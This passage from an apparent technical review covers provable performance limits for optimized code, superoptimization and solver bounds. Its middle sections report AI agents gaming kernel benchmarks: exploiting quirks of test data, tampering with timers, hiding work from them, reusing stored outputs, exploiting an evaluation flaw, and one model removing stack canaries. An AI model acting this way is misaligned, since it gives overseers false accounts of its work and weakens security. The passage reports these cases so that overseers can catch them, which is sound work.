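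All 66 narrow-format kernels passed the accuracy tests, which compared their outputs with a more precise calculation or, for whole numbers, required an exact match. But 18 handwritten kernels, some of which may not be among the 66, use a fixed scale suited to inputs between −1 and 1. Zhang and colleagues accepted this because all the test inputs were in that range. They also kept, with a note, one of Opus 5.5's kernels that exceeded the permitted error by up to 66% when the numbers were all very small. A user whose numbers are all that small would have to reject it.

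A limit that good programs can beat also makes weak results look better than they are. Kimi K3's average of 0.32 suggests that its kernels could become about three times faster. But Neon's average was six times as high, so Kimi K3's kernels could probably become at least six times faster, although the two averages may cover slightly different sets of kernels.

### Replacing 239 time steps with one transform

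The clearest change of algorithm was on a kernel called adi, which advances a two-dimensional grid through 239 time steps. In each step, the supplied code solves sets of equations along the rows and columns, so the work grows with the number of steps. Eight kernels, from models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, did nearly all the steps at once:

1. The kernel holds the edge of the grid at 1. Subtracting 1 from every value makes the edge zero, and each step then becomes a linear operation with fixed coefficients.
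2. Any grid with a zero edge is a sum of sine waves of different frequencies. A time step changes only the height of each wave, multiplying it by a factor *g* that depends on the wave's frequency and not on the data.
3. Repeating the step multiplies the height by *g* each time, so the program can raise *g* to a power instead of repeating the step.

height after 239 steps = *g*^238 × height after 1 step

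A wave with *g* = 0.99, for example, shrinks to about 9% of its height over the 238 steps. The program does the first step in the ordinary way because that step also reads the input's edge values, which may differ from 1. At the end, it adds the waves together to get the final grid. The time this takes doesn't depend on the number of steps, so a limit that counts 18 operations per grid point per step no longer applies.

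The method works for any input because the fixed edge and coefficients are part of the kernel's definition. Zhang and colleagues found earlier work that used the same idea for simpler kernels, but none for this type.

Whether such a kernel is useful depends on the application. Neon used a similar method for heat-3d, a three-dimensional heat simulation, and reached 12 times the limit on the benchmark's 1,046 steps. Zhang and colleagues then ran the same code with other numbers of steps. Below 56 steps, it advances one step at a time and is slower than an existing expert program. It matches the speed of Fable 5.2's step-by-step kernel at 128 steps and is faster than the researchers' unpublished code only from 256 steps. Some methods of seismic imaging need the state of the grid after every step, so they couldn't use the shortcut.

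Changing the algorithm doesn't always push a result past the limit. On another kernel, four models replaced a direct calculation with an iterative one and reached 10% to 81% of the speed the limit allows. An overseer who inspects only results above the limit would miss such changes.

### When the test inputs allow a shortcut

In an earlier round of the same study, some models beat the limit by using properties of the test data. The floyd-warshall kernel finds the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The test network had random link lengths, and each point happened to have about 25 links of length zero. These links connected the whole network, so every correct answer was 0. Four models used this to beat the limit by factors of 24 to 78.

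The ludcmp kernel solves systems of linear equations. The test matrices were all strictly diagonally dominant, meaning the diagonal entry in each row is larger than the rest of the row combined. For these matrices, a program can start from a guess and improve it repeatedly instead of using the slower general method. Five models did this and beat the limit by up to a factor of 54. On other matrices, the faster method slows down or fails.

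Zhang and colleagues replaced the random network with measured delays between computers on the Internet and replaced the special matrices with general ones. They then reran every model on both kernels. Only one new result beat the limit, and it did so with a narrower number format.

The researchers classified both shortcuts as reward hacking. This is debatable for ludcmp, because the task description given to the agents stated that the matrices were diagonally dominant. An engineer whose matrices always had that property would be right to use the faster method. The researchers wanted a general solver, but neither their description nor their inputs required one.

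*PERFOPT-Bench* describes the same difficulty. One agent worked out how the benchmark's tests exercised the program and fitted the code to those tests. Specializing code for one known workload can be good engineering, so the paper proposes replacing the data with equivalent data and checking whether a similar speedup remains.

### Faulty and manipulated measurements

Some results beat the limit only because the measurement is wrong. Lin and colleagues rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total, while their agents optimized the SOL-ExecBench problems.

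| Reason for rejection | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Lower precision than the task allowed | 259 |
| Tampering with the timing functions | 134 |
| Work hidden from the timer | 100 |
| Reuse of stored outputs | 67 |
| Other | 29 |

The most common reason for rejection, at 44%, looks much like what 66 of the Omokage kernels did legitimately. The difference is the accuracy of the output. Lin and colleagues also allow narrower formats if the results stay within tight tolerances. Using 16-bit arithmetic is therefore not enough reason to reject a kernel.

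The 14.5% figure covers only the cases that automatic checks and an AI judge caught. It includes submissions at any speed, since an agent can cheat and still submit a kernel slower than the limit. Lin and colleagues don't report how many legitimate kernels they rejected by mistake.

In the best-known case of a faulty evaluation, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced in February 2025 that its AI CUDA Engineer could make kernels 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary PyTorch code. Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which in several cases let them avoid the correctness check. Sakana AI apologized and said it had strengthened the evaluation, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

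The company's researchers later measured the effect of such flaws. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer system on 200 KernelBench tasks. Its average speedup was 3.13x, but fell to 1.49x when they excluded tasks with known flaws. Some of the false speedups were between 50x and 120x. Not all of the difference was due to cheating, because some of the excluded tasks had wasteful baselines.

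A computed limit would have exposed some of these claims immediately. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100 GPU, which takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. If the PyTorch version took 0.2 milliseconds, no valid kernel using the same method and number format could be more than 1.45 times faster, so a claimed 50-fold speedup would be false. If a task's baseline were 100 times slower than the limit, this check would not catch a false claim of a 50-fold speedup.

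### Checks to make, in order

An overseer can usually find the explanation with five checks. The first takes the least effort, and each later check relies on the results of the earlier ones.

1. **Recheck the limit's arithmetic.** The operation count, the units and the peak rate should match the task, the number format and the clock speed used in the test. This takes minutes and needs no access to the code.

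2. **Repeat the measurement where the agent can't change it.** The inputs should be new on every timed run, so that a kernel can't reuse earlier outputs. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, agents that could see the whole project got implausible speedups from stored results, and the researchers responded by adding rules to every agent's prompt. Keeping the evaluation code out of reach is safer than relying on such rules. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CANN Bench*, a benchmark for Huawei's AI processors, also give no credit for speed unless their system can confirm that the submitted kernel did the work.

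The overseer can then run the kernel in the application that will use it. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) measures how quickly a complete language-model server responds and whether the model stays accurate. A false kernel timing doesn't make the server faster. But if a kernel accounts for 5% of the server's runtime, even a real speedup saves at most 5%, which may be hard to measure.

3. **Test the outputs on hidden inputs.** These should include other sizes and ranges of values. Gao and colleagues publish 20 test cases for each kernel and keep another 80 hidden. Even hidden tests miss errors. In Omokage, an AI analyst read the code of kernels that had already passed and suspected 77 bugs, and a second agent reproduced 56 of them by running the code. The researchers then failed 28 kernels, including one that froze after about 2.5 million calls.

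4. **Time the kernel on realistic inputs.** A kernel can be correct on every input but fast only on the test data. If the speedup disappears, the overseer has to decide whether the inputs in real use will resemble the original ones.

5. **Find out what method the kernel uses, and recalculate the limit for it.** This means reading the code, which an AI system can help with. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) had two language models examine 453 kernels that had already beaten a stronger baseline and passed hidden tests. In Omokage, two AI analysts agreed on whether the work was legitimate in 177 of 180 sessions, though both could have missed the same well-hidden trick. If the kernel still beats the recalculated limit, either that limit is wrong or the earlier checks missed something.

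### What a limit has to state

A limit holds only for the algorithm, number format and inputs it assumes. The limits on Hume's test failed because they included loads and operations that better programs avoided. The floyd-warshall limit assumed a network whose routes had to be worked out, but the first set of inputs didn't contain such a network.

We can calculate three limits for jacobi-1d from the figures in the Omokage study. The table shows the highest speed each limit allows, as a multiple of the speed the researchers' limit allows.

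| What the limit assumes | Highest speed | Fastest result under Omokage's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every pass moves the whole array to and from memory | 1 | 12 (Sonnet 5.5) |
| The program does every pass in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but can keep data on the chip | 26 | 12 (Sonnet 5.5) |
| The program reads the input once and writes the output once, by any method | 441 | 201 (Gemini 4 Neon) |

The last limit follows from the amount of data. The benchmark makes 331 pairs of passes, and each pair moves 16 bytes per number, for a total of 5,296 bytes per number. Reading the input and writing the output once moves 12 bytes per number, about 1/441 as much. Neon's kernel is 201 times faster than the researchers' limit allows, but it takes 2.2 times as long as the limit for a single read and write.

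## Finding the provably best program by superoptimization

There is usually a gap between a computed limit and the best known result, and the optimum could lie anywhere in it. For very short programs, a superoptimizer can close that gap by trying every possible program in order of length. When it finds one that works, it has already ruled out everything shorter. Ordinary compilers can't do this because, as *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (2026) describes, they apply a fixed sequence of analyses and rewrites.

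### Massalin's search for the shortest program

Massalin (1987), in *Superoptimizer*, built the first program of this kind for the Motorola 68020 processor. The user supplies a working program and chooses which of the processor's instructions the search may use. The search then has four steps:

1. Generate every program of one instruction, then every program of two, and so on.
2. Skip any program that contains a sequence with a known shorter equivalent.
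3. Run each remaining program on test inputs and discard it if an output is wrong.
4. Stop at the first program that passes, and check that it is correct on all inputs.

Steps 2 and 3 can't discard the shortest correct program, because they remove only programs that contain a replaceable sequence, and so aren't the shortest, or that give a wrong output. The tests can still pass a program that fails on some untested input, so the final check is essential. Massalin did this check by hand and had yet to find an incorrect program.

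The tests made the method practical. An earlier version converted each program to a logical formula and compared formulas. It could check about 40 programs per second and find solutions of up to three instructions. With tests, the speed rose to 50,000 programs per second, because most wrong programs fail on the first or second input.

Massalin's main example is the sign function, which returns −1 for a negative number, 0 for zero and 1 for a positive number. The compiler's version had nine instructions, and Massalin thought a clever programmer could manage six. The superoptimizer found a version with four and no jumps. On Intel's 8086, three are enough. Cox (2008), in a post also called *Superoptimizer*, gives the same three, which start with the number x in a register called ax and leave the answer in dx:

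| Instruction | Effect | x = −5 | x = 0 | x = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cwd | Fills dx with copies of x's sign bit | dx = −1 | dx = 0 | dx = 0 |
| neg ax | Negates x and sets the carry flag to 1 unless x was 0 | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 1 |
| adc dx, dx | Replaces dx with dx + dx + carry | dx = −1 | dx = 0 | dx = 1 |

Four instructions is the minimum on Motorola's processor, but Intel's has an instruction that extracts the sign in one step. "Shortest" therefore always means shortest with the instructions the search was allowed to use.

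### Why the search stops at about a dozen instructions

If each position in a program has *c* possible instructions, there are *c*^ℓ programs of length ℓ. The table uses *c* = 64, as in the smallest sorting problem discussed below, and Massalin's rate of 50,000 tests per second.

| Length | Programs | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17 million | 6 minutes |
| 6 | 69 billion | 16 days |
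| 8 | 281 trillion | 180 years |
| 11 | 7.4 × 10^19 | 47 million years |

On a computer a million times as fast, a search could cover programs only about three instructions longer in the same time.

Massalin still found programs of 12 instructions in several hours by restricting the instruction set and skipping replaceable sequences. At 50,000 tests per second, the search could test 900 million programs in five hours, which allows only five or six possibilities per position on average. *A Hacker's Assistant* (2008), which describes a later superoptimizer called Aha!, gives a practical limit of four instructions on most machines.

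A compiler can't spend hours on each short sequence, but it can reuse stored results. In 1992, Granlund and Kenner used Massalin's method to produce such results in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*.

A superoptimizer has to search for longer programs in pieces, which weakens the guarantee. Massalin's longest result, an 18-instruction program that converts eight decimal digits to binary, came from three separate searches. Even if each piece is as short as possible, a program that doesn't divide the work in this way could be shorter.

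Searching small pieces of a program can still correct a computed limit. The limit of 1,092 cycles on Hume's task counted one operation too many for finding an input's next node. An exhaustive search of two-instruction programs should have revealed the error before anyone relied on the limit.

### What later systems guarantee

Later superoptimizers handle larger programs or check them more rigorously, but most of them no longer prove that their result is the best possible.

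| System | Programs it handles | What it shows about the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Massalin's | About 12 instructions | No shorter program exists with the chosen instructions |
| Denali | Short instruction sequences | Nothing beyond the forms that its rules can reach |
| Souper | Fragments of a compiler's internal code | Nothing beyond the candidates it tried |
| STOKE | Up to about 15 instructions, without loops | Nothing |
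| TASO | Neural-network operations | Nothing beyond combinations of existing kernels |
| Mirage | Small groups of neural-network operations | The result is the best within a restricted set of designs |

Denali uses an e-graph, as *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026) explains. An e-graph compactly stores many equivalent forms of an expression. If the original program computes 2*x*, for example, known rules add the forms *x* + *x* and *x* shifted left by one bit to the e-graph. Denali then searches the stored forms for an efficient one. It can't find the best program if the rules don't connect that program to the original.

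Souper works inside the LLVM compiler and uses a solver to check its candidates. The solver looks for an input on which the original and the candidate give different outputs, and if it proves that none exists, the two are equivalent. According to *PrediPrune* (2025), Souper shrank the Clang compiler's program file by 4.4% by finding improvements that LLVM's usual methods miss. But compiling a standard set of benchmark programs with it took about 37 hours. The solver proves only that a candidate is correct, so a better fragment may exist among those Souper never tried.

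STOKE makes random changes to a program and tends to keep those that improve its correctness or speed. According to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026), this random search extended superoptimization to larger pieces of loop-free code. The table's 15-instruction limit is the length of the longest programs in earlier superoptimization datasets, according to *SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025). A random search can miss a better program however long it runs, so failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

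Another system, LENS, combines exhaustive, random and solver-based search. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, say that LENS can optimize up to 21 instructions but can't handle branches or optimize for measured runtime.

TASO and Mirage optimize tensor programs, which combine operations on large arrays, such as the matrix multiplications in a neural network. As Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Mirage*, TASO rearranges the operations but has to build the result from a fixed set of kernels, which limits how fast the result can run. Mirage can also design new kernels. In one example, a model normalizes an array and then multiplies it by a matrix. Mirage moved the normalization's division after the multiplication, which let a single kernel do both steps. On an A100 GPU, this kernel was 1.9 times as fast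 as the handwritten kernels in existing systems, and on an H100 it was 1.6 times as fast.

Mirage tests each design on random inputs, using arithmetic in which two different programs are unlikely to agree by chance. Repeating the test makes the probability of error as small as the user wants. The test works only for programs built from a limited set of operations, such as matrix multiplication, division and some uses of exponentials.

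Wu and colleagues also guarantee optimality, but only among the designs that Mirage searches. Mirage splits a large program into parts and optimizes each separately. Within a part, it searches exhaustively at the two upper levels of the GPU's organization but uses fixed patterns at the lowest. The guarantee therefore doesn't show that the complete program is the fastest possible.

### Sorting three, four and five numbers

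Programs that sort long lists make many calls to short routines that sort three to five numbers. In 2023, Mankowitz and colleagues at Google DeepMind used AlphaDev, an agent trained by trial and error, to write these routines one instruction at a time. They rewarded it for correct outputs and for short or fast programs.

| Numbers to sort | Best human program | AlphaDev's program |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 instructions | 17 |
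| 4 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 | 46 | 42 |

For three numbers, the researchers also reported proving by exhaustive search that "no program shorter than 17 instructions exists". They had to enumerate about 10^32 programs, which took more than three days.

Within two months, Neri (2023) published two shorter programs in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*. One has 14 instructions and uses a loop. The other, which has 15 instructions and no jumps, compares the three numbers with one another, combines the results into an index, and uses a small table to look up where each number belongs.

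Ullrich and Hack (2024) reconciled these results in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*. They allowed only four kinds of instruction: a copy, a comparison and two copies that take effect only after a particular comparison result. They assumed the numbers were already in the processor's registers. Without its three loads and three stores, AlphaDev's 17-instruction program has 11 instructions, and an exhaustive search found no shorter program. The original claim is therefore correct for these four kinds of instruction, which Ullrich and Hack presume were the ones AlphaDev's developers searched, but false for the processor's full instruction set, which Neri used.

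On this task, a few tests are enough to prove a program correct. The allowed instructions can only compare and move numbers, so a program that sorts all six orderings of 1, 2 and 3 will sort any three numbers. A program for four numbers needs 24 tests, and one for five needs 120.

Ullrich and Hack reduced the search in three main ways without risking the loss of every shortest program:

- If two partial programs have the same effect, they keep only one.
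- They drop a partial program that has overwritten a number it still needs.
- They calculate in advance how many instructions it takes to sort each ordering separately. If one ordering can't be sorted in the instructions that remain, they drop the partial program.

For four numbers, a search that also discarded unpromising partial programs found a 20-instruction program in 2.4 seconds. This shortcut can miss solutions, so proving that no 19-instruction program exists required a search without it, which took two weeks, about 500,000 times as long.

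The 20-instruction program uses the same five compare-and-swap steps as the standard human solution. AlphaDev hadn't improved on that solution because no shorter one exists with these instructions, which nobody could have known from AlphaDev's failure alone.

| Numbers to sort | Possible programs of the length shown | Shortest length reported | Proved minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10^19.9 | 11 | Yes |
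| 4 | 10^40.0 | 20 | Yes |
| 5 | 10^71.2 | About 33 | No |
| 6 | 10^108.4 | About 45 | No |

The lengths don't include loads and stores. Subtracting five loads and five stores from AlphaDev's 42 instructions leaves 32, so the best length for five numbers may already be lower than 33. The counts of possible programs for three to five numbers are also based on using one spare register, so the proofs may not hold for programs that use more.

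The same study shows that a shorter program may still exist when a random search fails to find one. Ullrich and Hack gave STOKE several working programs for sorting three numbers, including the standard 12-instruction solution. STOKE never found an 11-instruction program, although 5,602 of them exist.

Researchers have also proved the minimum number of steps for some sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of compare-and-swap steps. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020) established that 11 inputs need 35 steps and 12 inputs need 39. The search for 11 inputs was too large for a person to check, so the researchers had the search produce a certificate, which they checked with a formally verified program.

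For 31 inputs, the best known network has 180 steps. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI agent that spent about two and a half hours trying to find a smaller one. The agent confirmed that the known network works and that removing any single step breaks it, but it found no smaller one. It rightly didn't claim that a 179-step network was impossible, since all its searches had started from the known network.

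### The shortest program may not be the fastest

Two programs with the same number of instructions can take different times to run. Some instructions are slower than others, and a processor can execute several at once only if none depends on another's result.

Ullrich and Hack timed all 5,602 of the shortest programs for sorting three numbers. The fastest took 5.8 milliseconds and the slowest took 10.9. AlphaDev's program took 6.7. An ordinary C++ program took 6.6 milliseconds, although it compiled to 18 instructions, including loads and stores, and AlphaDev's has 17. Neri's plain C++ version also compiled to 18 instructions, and it ran 6% to 29% faster than AlphaDev's, depending on the compiler and processor.

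Other instructions can make a program both shorter and faster. Many processors can find the smaller or larger of two numbers in a single instruction. Using these instructions, Ullrich and Hack sorted three numbers with an eight-instruction program that took 4.57 milliseconds. The fastest 11-instruction program took 27% longer, even though no shorter program is possible with the instructions it was allowed to use.

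Mankowitz and colleagues also based their five-number sorting routine for a widely used C++ library on a 43-instruction program instead of the 42-instruction one, because the longer program led to more efficient C++ code. Their new routines sped up sorting by up to 70% for lists of five numbers but by only about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000.

Proving that a program is the fastest is much harder than proving that it is the shortest, because the proof must also rule out longer programs. Suppose a processor can finish six instructions per cycle and the best known program takes ten cycles. A program that takes nine cycles could have up to 54 instructions. With 64 possibilities for each instruction, there are more than 10^97 programs of that length. For four numbers, Ullrich and Hack found over 2.2 million shortest programs, too many to time them all, so they timed a sample of 4,000.

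### Language models as superoptimizers

Language models can optimize much longer programs because they don't try every possibility. Wei and colleagues collected 8,072 programs averaging 130 lines, many with loops. They gave the models assembly code that the compiler gcc had already optimized at a high setting, and asked for a faster version.

Their own model, SuperCoder, started as a small open-weight model whose output passed all the tests for 61.4% of programs, with an average speedup of 1.10×. They trained it with a reward equal to the speedup if the program passed every test and zero otherwise. After training, its output passed all the tests for 95.0% of programs, and the average speedup was 1.46×.

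Claude Opus 4, the best of the 23 models that Wei and colleagues tested without further training, had an average speedup of 1.43 but was correct on only 51.5% of programs. Each failure counted as a speedup of 1. Without the failures, the average was about 1.8 for Opus 4 and 1.5 for SuperCoder. SuperCoder did better overall because it was correct more often, although the two models may have succeeded on different programs.

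These speedups don't show how close the programs are to the optimum. When SuperCoder made eight attempts at each program and kept the fastest correct one, its average speedup rose from 1.46 to 1.93. Its single attempts therefore left considerable room for improvement, and the best of eight may too. Wei and colleagues had no optimal programs to compare with. For one training experiment, they used the best of eight attempts as the correct answer.

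Some of the gains may also come from changing what the program does. Wei and colleagues found that Opus 4 had removed stack canaries, values that a program checks to detect certain memory attacks, from some of its programs. A program without this check can pass every ordinary test but is less secure. The tests also covered only 96.2% of lines and 87.3% of branches.

Later work has mostly used the same kind of measure. *QiMeng-NeuComBack* (2025) reports speedups over another compiler, clang, for 16 correct programs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) compares the rewards researchers have used to train or guide such systems, and those it describes are typically based on correctness and speedup.

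A compiler can sometimes show that a model's optimized program could still be faster. In an example from *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (2026), a language model replaced a loop that counted the 1s in a binary number with a built-in operation for that purpose. The compiler hadn't found this improvement by itself, but after the replacement it could make the program process several numbers at once. On suitable hardware, this made the program another four times faster, so the model's version had taken at least four times as long as the best possible program.

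An overseer could measure how much longer a model's program is than the shortest possible one on tasks where exhaustive search has already found the shortest, such as sorting four numbers, which takes 20 instructions. A good result on these tasks wouldn't show that the model does equally well on 130-line programs.

### What theory rules out

No superoptimizer can work for every program, because no method can always determine whether two programs are equivalent. For any program P, we can write a second program that runs P and then returns 0. If P eventually stops, the second program is equivalent to one that just returns 0, but if P runs forever, it isn't. A method that could always decide equivalence could therefore also decide whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

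Manuel Blum's 1967 speedup theorem shows that some computable functions have no fastest program. For one such function, any program with running time *t* can be replaced by one with a running time of at most log₂ *t* on all but finitely many inputs. The new program can be replaced in the same way, without end, which means a program's distance from the optimum is undefined.

Neither result is much of an obstacle for short programs without loops. Blum's theorem concerns specially constructed functions with infinitely many inputs, and its speedups may fail on finitely many of them. A routine that sorts four 32-bit numbers has only finitely many inputs, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

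A program without loops also always stops, so we can in principle decide whether two such programs are equivalent by running both on every input. At a billion tests per second, this takes about four seconds for one 32-bit input but 585 years for two. Superoptimizers therefore use solvers or exploit special properties of the task, like the one that reduces sorting three numbers to six tests.

A shortest program always exists for these tasks, because only finitely many programs are shorter than one that already works. The obstacle to finding it is the number of programs to search. Hume's task also has a fixed size, so it has a fastest program. But the best known solution takes 960 cycles with 23 instruction slots each, or 22,080 slots. The longest sorting program that Ullrich and Hack proved minimal has only 20 instructions.

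## Using mathematical bounds and problems with known answers

Exhaustive search can prove that a 20-instruction program is optimal, but it isn't feasible for a delivery route through a thousand towns or a chip layout. For such problems, an overseer can sometimes prove a limit on how good any solution can be without finding the best one. Researchers can also build test problems around a known best answer and measure how close an optimizer comes to it.

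### Relaxing a problem to get a limit

A relaxation is an easier version of a problem, made by dropping some of its constraints. Every solution to the original problem is still allowed, so the best relaxed solution is at least as good as the best original one. In a minimization problem, the relaxed minimum is therefore a lower bound on the real minimum.

Suppose a company has to rent servers with at least 7 GPUs and 9 terabytes of memory in total.

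| Server | Price per hour | GPUs | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type P | $5 | 2 | 1 TB |
| Type M | $4 | 1 | 3 TB |

An agent proposes renting three servers of type P and two of type M for $23. To find out how much cheaper a plan could be, we can drop the rule that servers come in whole numbers. The cheapest plan is then 2.4 of type P and 2.2 of type M, which provides exactly what the company needs for $20.80. No real plan can cost less than that, and since whole servers cost a whole number of dollars, the lower limit is $21. The fractional plan can't be used itself, and rounding both numbers up gives a poor plan that costs $27.

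The agent's plan is therefore at most $2, or 9.5%, above the minimum. The $2 is a certified gap, the difference between a valid result and a proven limit. The true gap may be smaller.

### Proving the limit with prices

The limit depends on the claim that even fractional servers can't meet the need for less than $20.80. Linear-programming duality gives a short proof. A linear program is a problem like the relaxed one above, in which the cost and the constraints are weighted sums and the variables can take fractional values. Each linear program has a dual, a second linear program whose solutions are limits on the first. Here, a solution to the dual is a price for each resource. With a GPU at $2.20 and a terabyte at $0.60, the values are:

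- type P: 2 × 2.20 + 1 × 0.60 = $5.00
- type M: 1 × 2.20 + 3 × 0.60 = $4.00
- what the company needs: 7 × 2.20 + 9 × 0.60 = $20.80

No server contains resources worth more than its rent, and every acceptable plan contains at least $20.80 worth of resources. Every acceptable plan therefore costs at least $20.80.

Other prices also give valid limits, as long as none is negative and no server's resources are worth more than its rent. For example, prices of $2 and $0.50 give a weaker limit of $18.50. If both programs have a solution that meets their constraints, the best prices give a limit equal to the relaxed minimum. This result is called strong duality. An overseer who receives the prices with the plan can check the limit with three lines of arithmetic, without trusting the program that found the prices.

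### How a solver closes the gap

A mixed-integer solver narrows its reported gap partly by dividing the problem into cases, which raises the lower bound. The relaxed plan used 2.4 servers of type P, but any real plan has either at most two or at least three. The solver relaxes each case separately:

| Case | Cheapest relaxed plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| At most two of type P | 2 of type P, 3 of type M | $22 |
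| At least three of type P | 3 of type P, 2 of type M | $23 |

Every real plan belongs to one of these cases, so none can cost less than $22. The first plan in the table uses whole servers and costs $22, so it is optimal and the gap is zero. The agent's plan was 4.5% above the optimum. Before the split, the limit was $21, so the overseer could have certified even the optimal plan only to within 4.8%. On large problems, the number of cases often grows too fast for the solver to finish, and it stops with the gap still above zero.

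### Agents' schedules against proven limits

*Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues, 2026) used limits of this kind to judge AI agents. In its largest problems, each of 100 jobs has to visit 1,000 machines in a fixed order, each machine can handle only one job at a time, and the goal is to finish everything as early as possible. If machines could handle any number of jobs at once, no job would wait, and the longest job would determine the finishing time. In one of these problems, the longest job takes 522,298 time units, so no schedule can finish sooner than that.

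A Claude Opus 5 agent started from a simple schedule of 593,321 units. It wrote four programs to shorten the schedule, but the best reached only 592,865, an improvement of less than 0.1%. The schedule was still 13.5% above the limit, though the agent's progress alone might have suggested that little was left to gain. After 42 minutes, the agent changed its approach. It fixed a target finishing time, searched for a schedule without conflicts that met it, and lowered the target after each success. Four minutes later it had a schedule of 540,999, and it ended at 527,000, within 0.9% of the limit. The session took 102 minutes and cost about $10. The agent had been told to get below 540,000, which may have encouraged it to keep looking.

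Albrecht and colleagues then ran the agent's final program, unchanged, on all ten problems in the same family. Using 16 processor cores for 30 minutes, the program produced schedules 0.0% to 1.6% above the limits. Two commercial solvers on the same computer produced schedules 2.6% to 5.3% and 2.4% to 4.2% above them. On two problems, the agent's program reached the limit, which proves those schedules optimal.

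A Claude Opus 5.5 agent later solved two more problems to optimality, partly by targeting the limit directly. On each problem, only one of 34 such attempts succeeded. On a third problem, 58 attempts failed, and it is unclear whether its optimum is above the limit or the search was too weak.

A better limit can also shrink the gap while the schedule stays the same. In another set of problems, two vehicles carry jobs between machines. An agent's schedule for the largest problem took 499 time units, 29% above the best published limit of 386.8. That limit left out the trips vehicles make while empty. Albrecht and colleagues calculated the least empty travel that any schedule needs, which raised the limit to 456 and cut the gap to 9.4%.

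The new limits also showed that no valid schedule could achieve eleven of the published results on the problem files as distributed. Some may be honest results on different data. When the researchers recalculated the older limits for two of the files, they got different values from the published ones, which suggests that the earlier authors had used other versions.

### The Held-Karp bound

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The best-known lower bound on its length, the Held-Karp bound, comes from a relaxation that allows fractions of a road, such as half of the road between two cities. For any group of cities, the roads connecting it to the remaining cities must add up to at least two. *Semi-Streaming Estimation of the Held–Karp Bound and Graph-Metric TSP Cost* (2026) explains that the bound can't exceed the length of the best tour,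 because a real tour has to enter and leave every group and so always satisfies this rule. The rule excludes short routes that aren't valid tours, such as two separate loops. There are far too many groups to list, but a solver can start by applying the rule to a few and add others only when its current answer breaks the rule for them.

The Held-Karp bound is usually very close to the length of the best tour. *Asymptotic experimental analysis for the Held-Karp traveling salesman bound* (Johnson, McGeoch and Rothberg, 1996) found that the best tour was on average less than 0.8% above the bound for many kinds of random problem. For the real-world problems in a standard collection, the difference was almost always under 2%. University of Waterloo figures for a million random problems of each size give average differences of 0.77% for 100 cities, 0.80% for 200 and 0.79% for 300. If an agent's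 tour of 300 random cities is 5% above the bound, it is certainly within 5% of the optimum and typically about 4.2% above the optimum.

Goemans and Bertsimas offered a partial explanation in *Probabilistic Analysis of the Held and Karp Lower Bound* (1991). They proved that when many cities are placed at random in a plane, the bound grows in proportion to the square root of the number of cities. The length of the best tour grows at the same rate, so the ratio between them approaches a constant.

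No such guarantee covers unusual problems. *Maximum Entropy is a 10/7-Approximation Algorithm for the TSP* (Jin, Klein and Williamson, 2026) describes a long-standing conjecture that the best tour is never more than 4/3 times the bound. Some problems come arbitrarily close to that ratio. For 40 years, the lowest proven limit on the ratio was 1.5, and a later proof lowered it by only 10^−36. An overseer with an unusual road network therefore can't assume that the bound is within 1% of the optimum.

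The same 1996 study shows that estimating the optimum instead of bounding it can mislead researchers. For N random cities in a square of area 1, the shortest tour is about 0.7124 × √N long when N is large. Researchers had commonly used 0.749 or 0.765 instead of 0.7124. A method whose tours were 5% too long would have looked optimal when compared with 0.749 × √N. According to Johnson and colleagues, the correction undermined many claims of good performance.

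### Building a problem around its answer

A test problem has a planted optimum if its builder picked an answer first and then designed the problem so that no other answer is better. The builder knows the best answer without solving the problem, so the problem can be far too large to solve exactly.

Chang, Cong and Xie (2003), in *Optimality and Scalability Study of Existing Placement Algorithms*, used this idea to test programs for chip placement. These programs arrange a circuit's modules on a chip so that the wires between them are short. A net is a set of modules that have to be connected, and its wire length is half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around them, measured between the modules' centers. The researchers' method, PEKO, has three steps:

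1. Arrange equal-sized modules in a nearly square grid.
2. Create each net from modules that fill the smallest possible rectangle.
3. Remove the positions and give the placement program only the list of nets.

The proof that the original arrangement is optimal uses a relaxation, which places each net separately and ignores all the others. A net's shortest possible length then depends only on how many modules it connects, and no arrangement of the whole circuit can have a total length below the sum of these shortest lengths. In a real circuit, the nets usually can't all have their shortest lengths at once, but PEKO builds circuits in which they can. In the paper's small example, six two-module nets, two three-module nets and two four-module nets connect nine modules. The shortest lengths are 1, 2 and 2 respectively, so the optimum is 6 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 14.

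Chang and colleagues gave their planted circuits the same numbers of modules and net sizes as 18 real IBM circuits, which had 12,506 to 210,341 modules. They ran three academic programs and one commercial program, QPlace, once on each planted circuit.

| Program | Average wire length / optimum | Worst of the 18 |
|---|---|---|
| mPL | 1.46 | 1.66 |
| QPlace | 1.84 | 1.96 |
| Dragon | 2.09 | 2.50 |
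| Capo | 2.38 | 2.53 |

Until then, nobody had known the optimum for circuits of this size, so a comparison among these programs would have used mPL's results as the reference. Measured against the planted answers, mPL's wires were 46% longer than necessary. When the circuits were ten times larger, they were 71% longer than necessary on the nine circuits mPL could finish.

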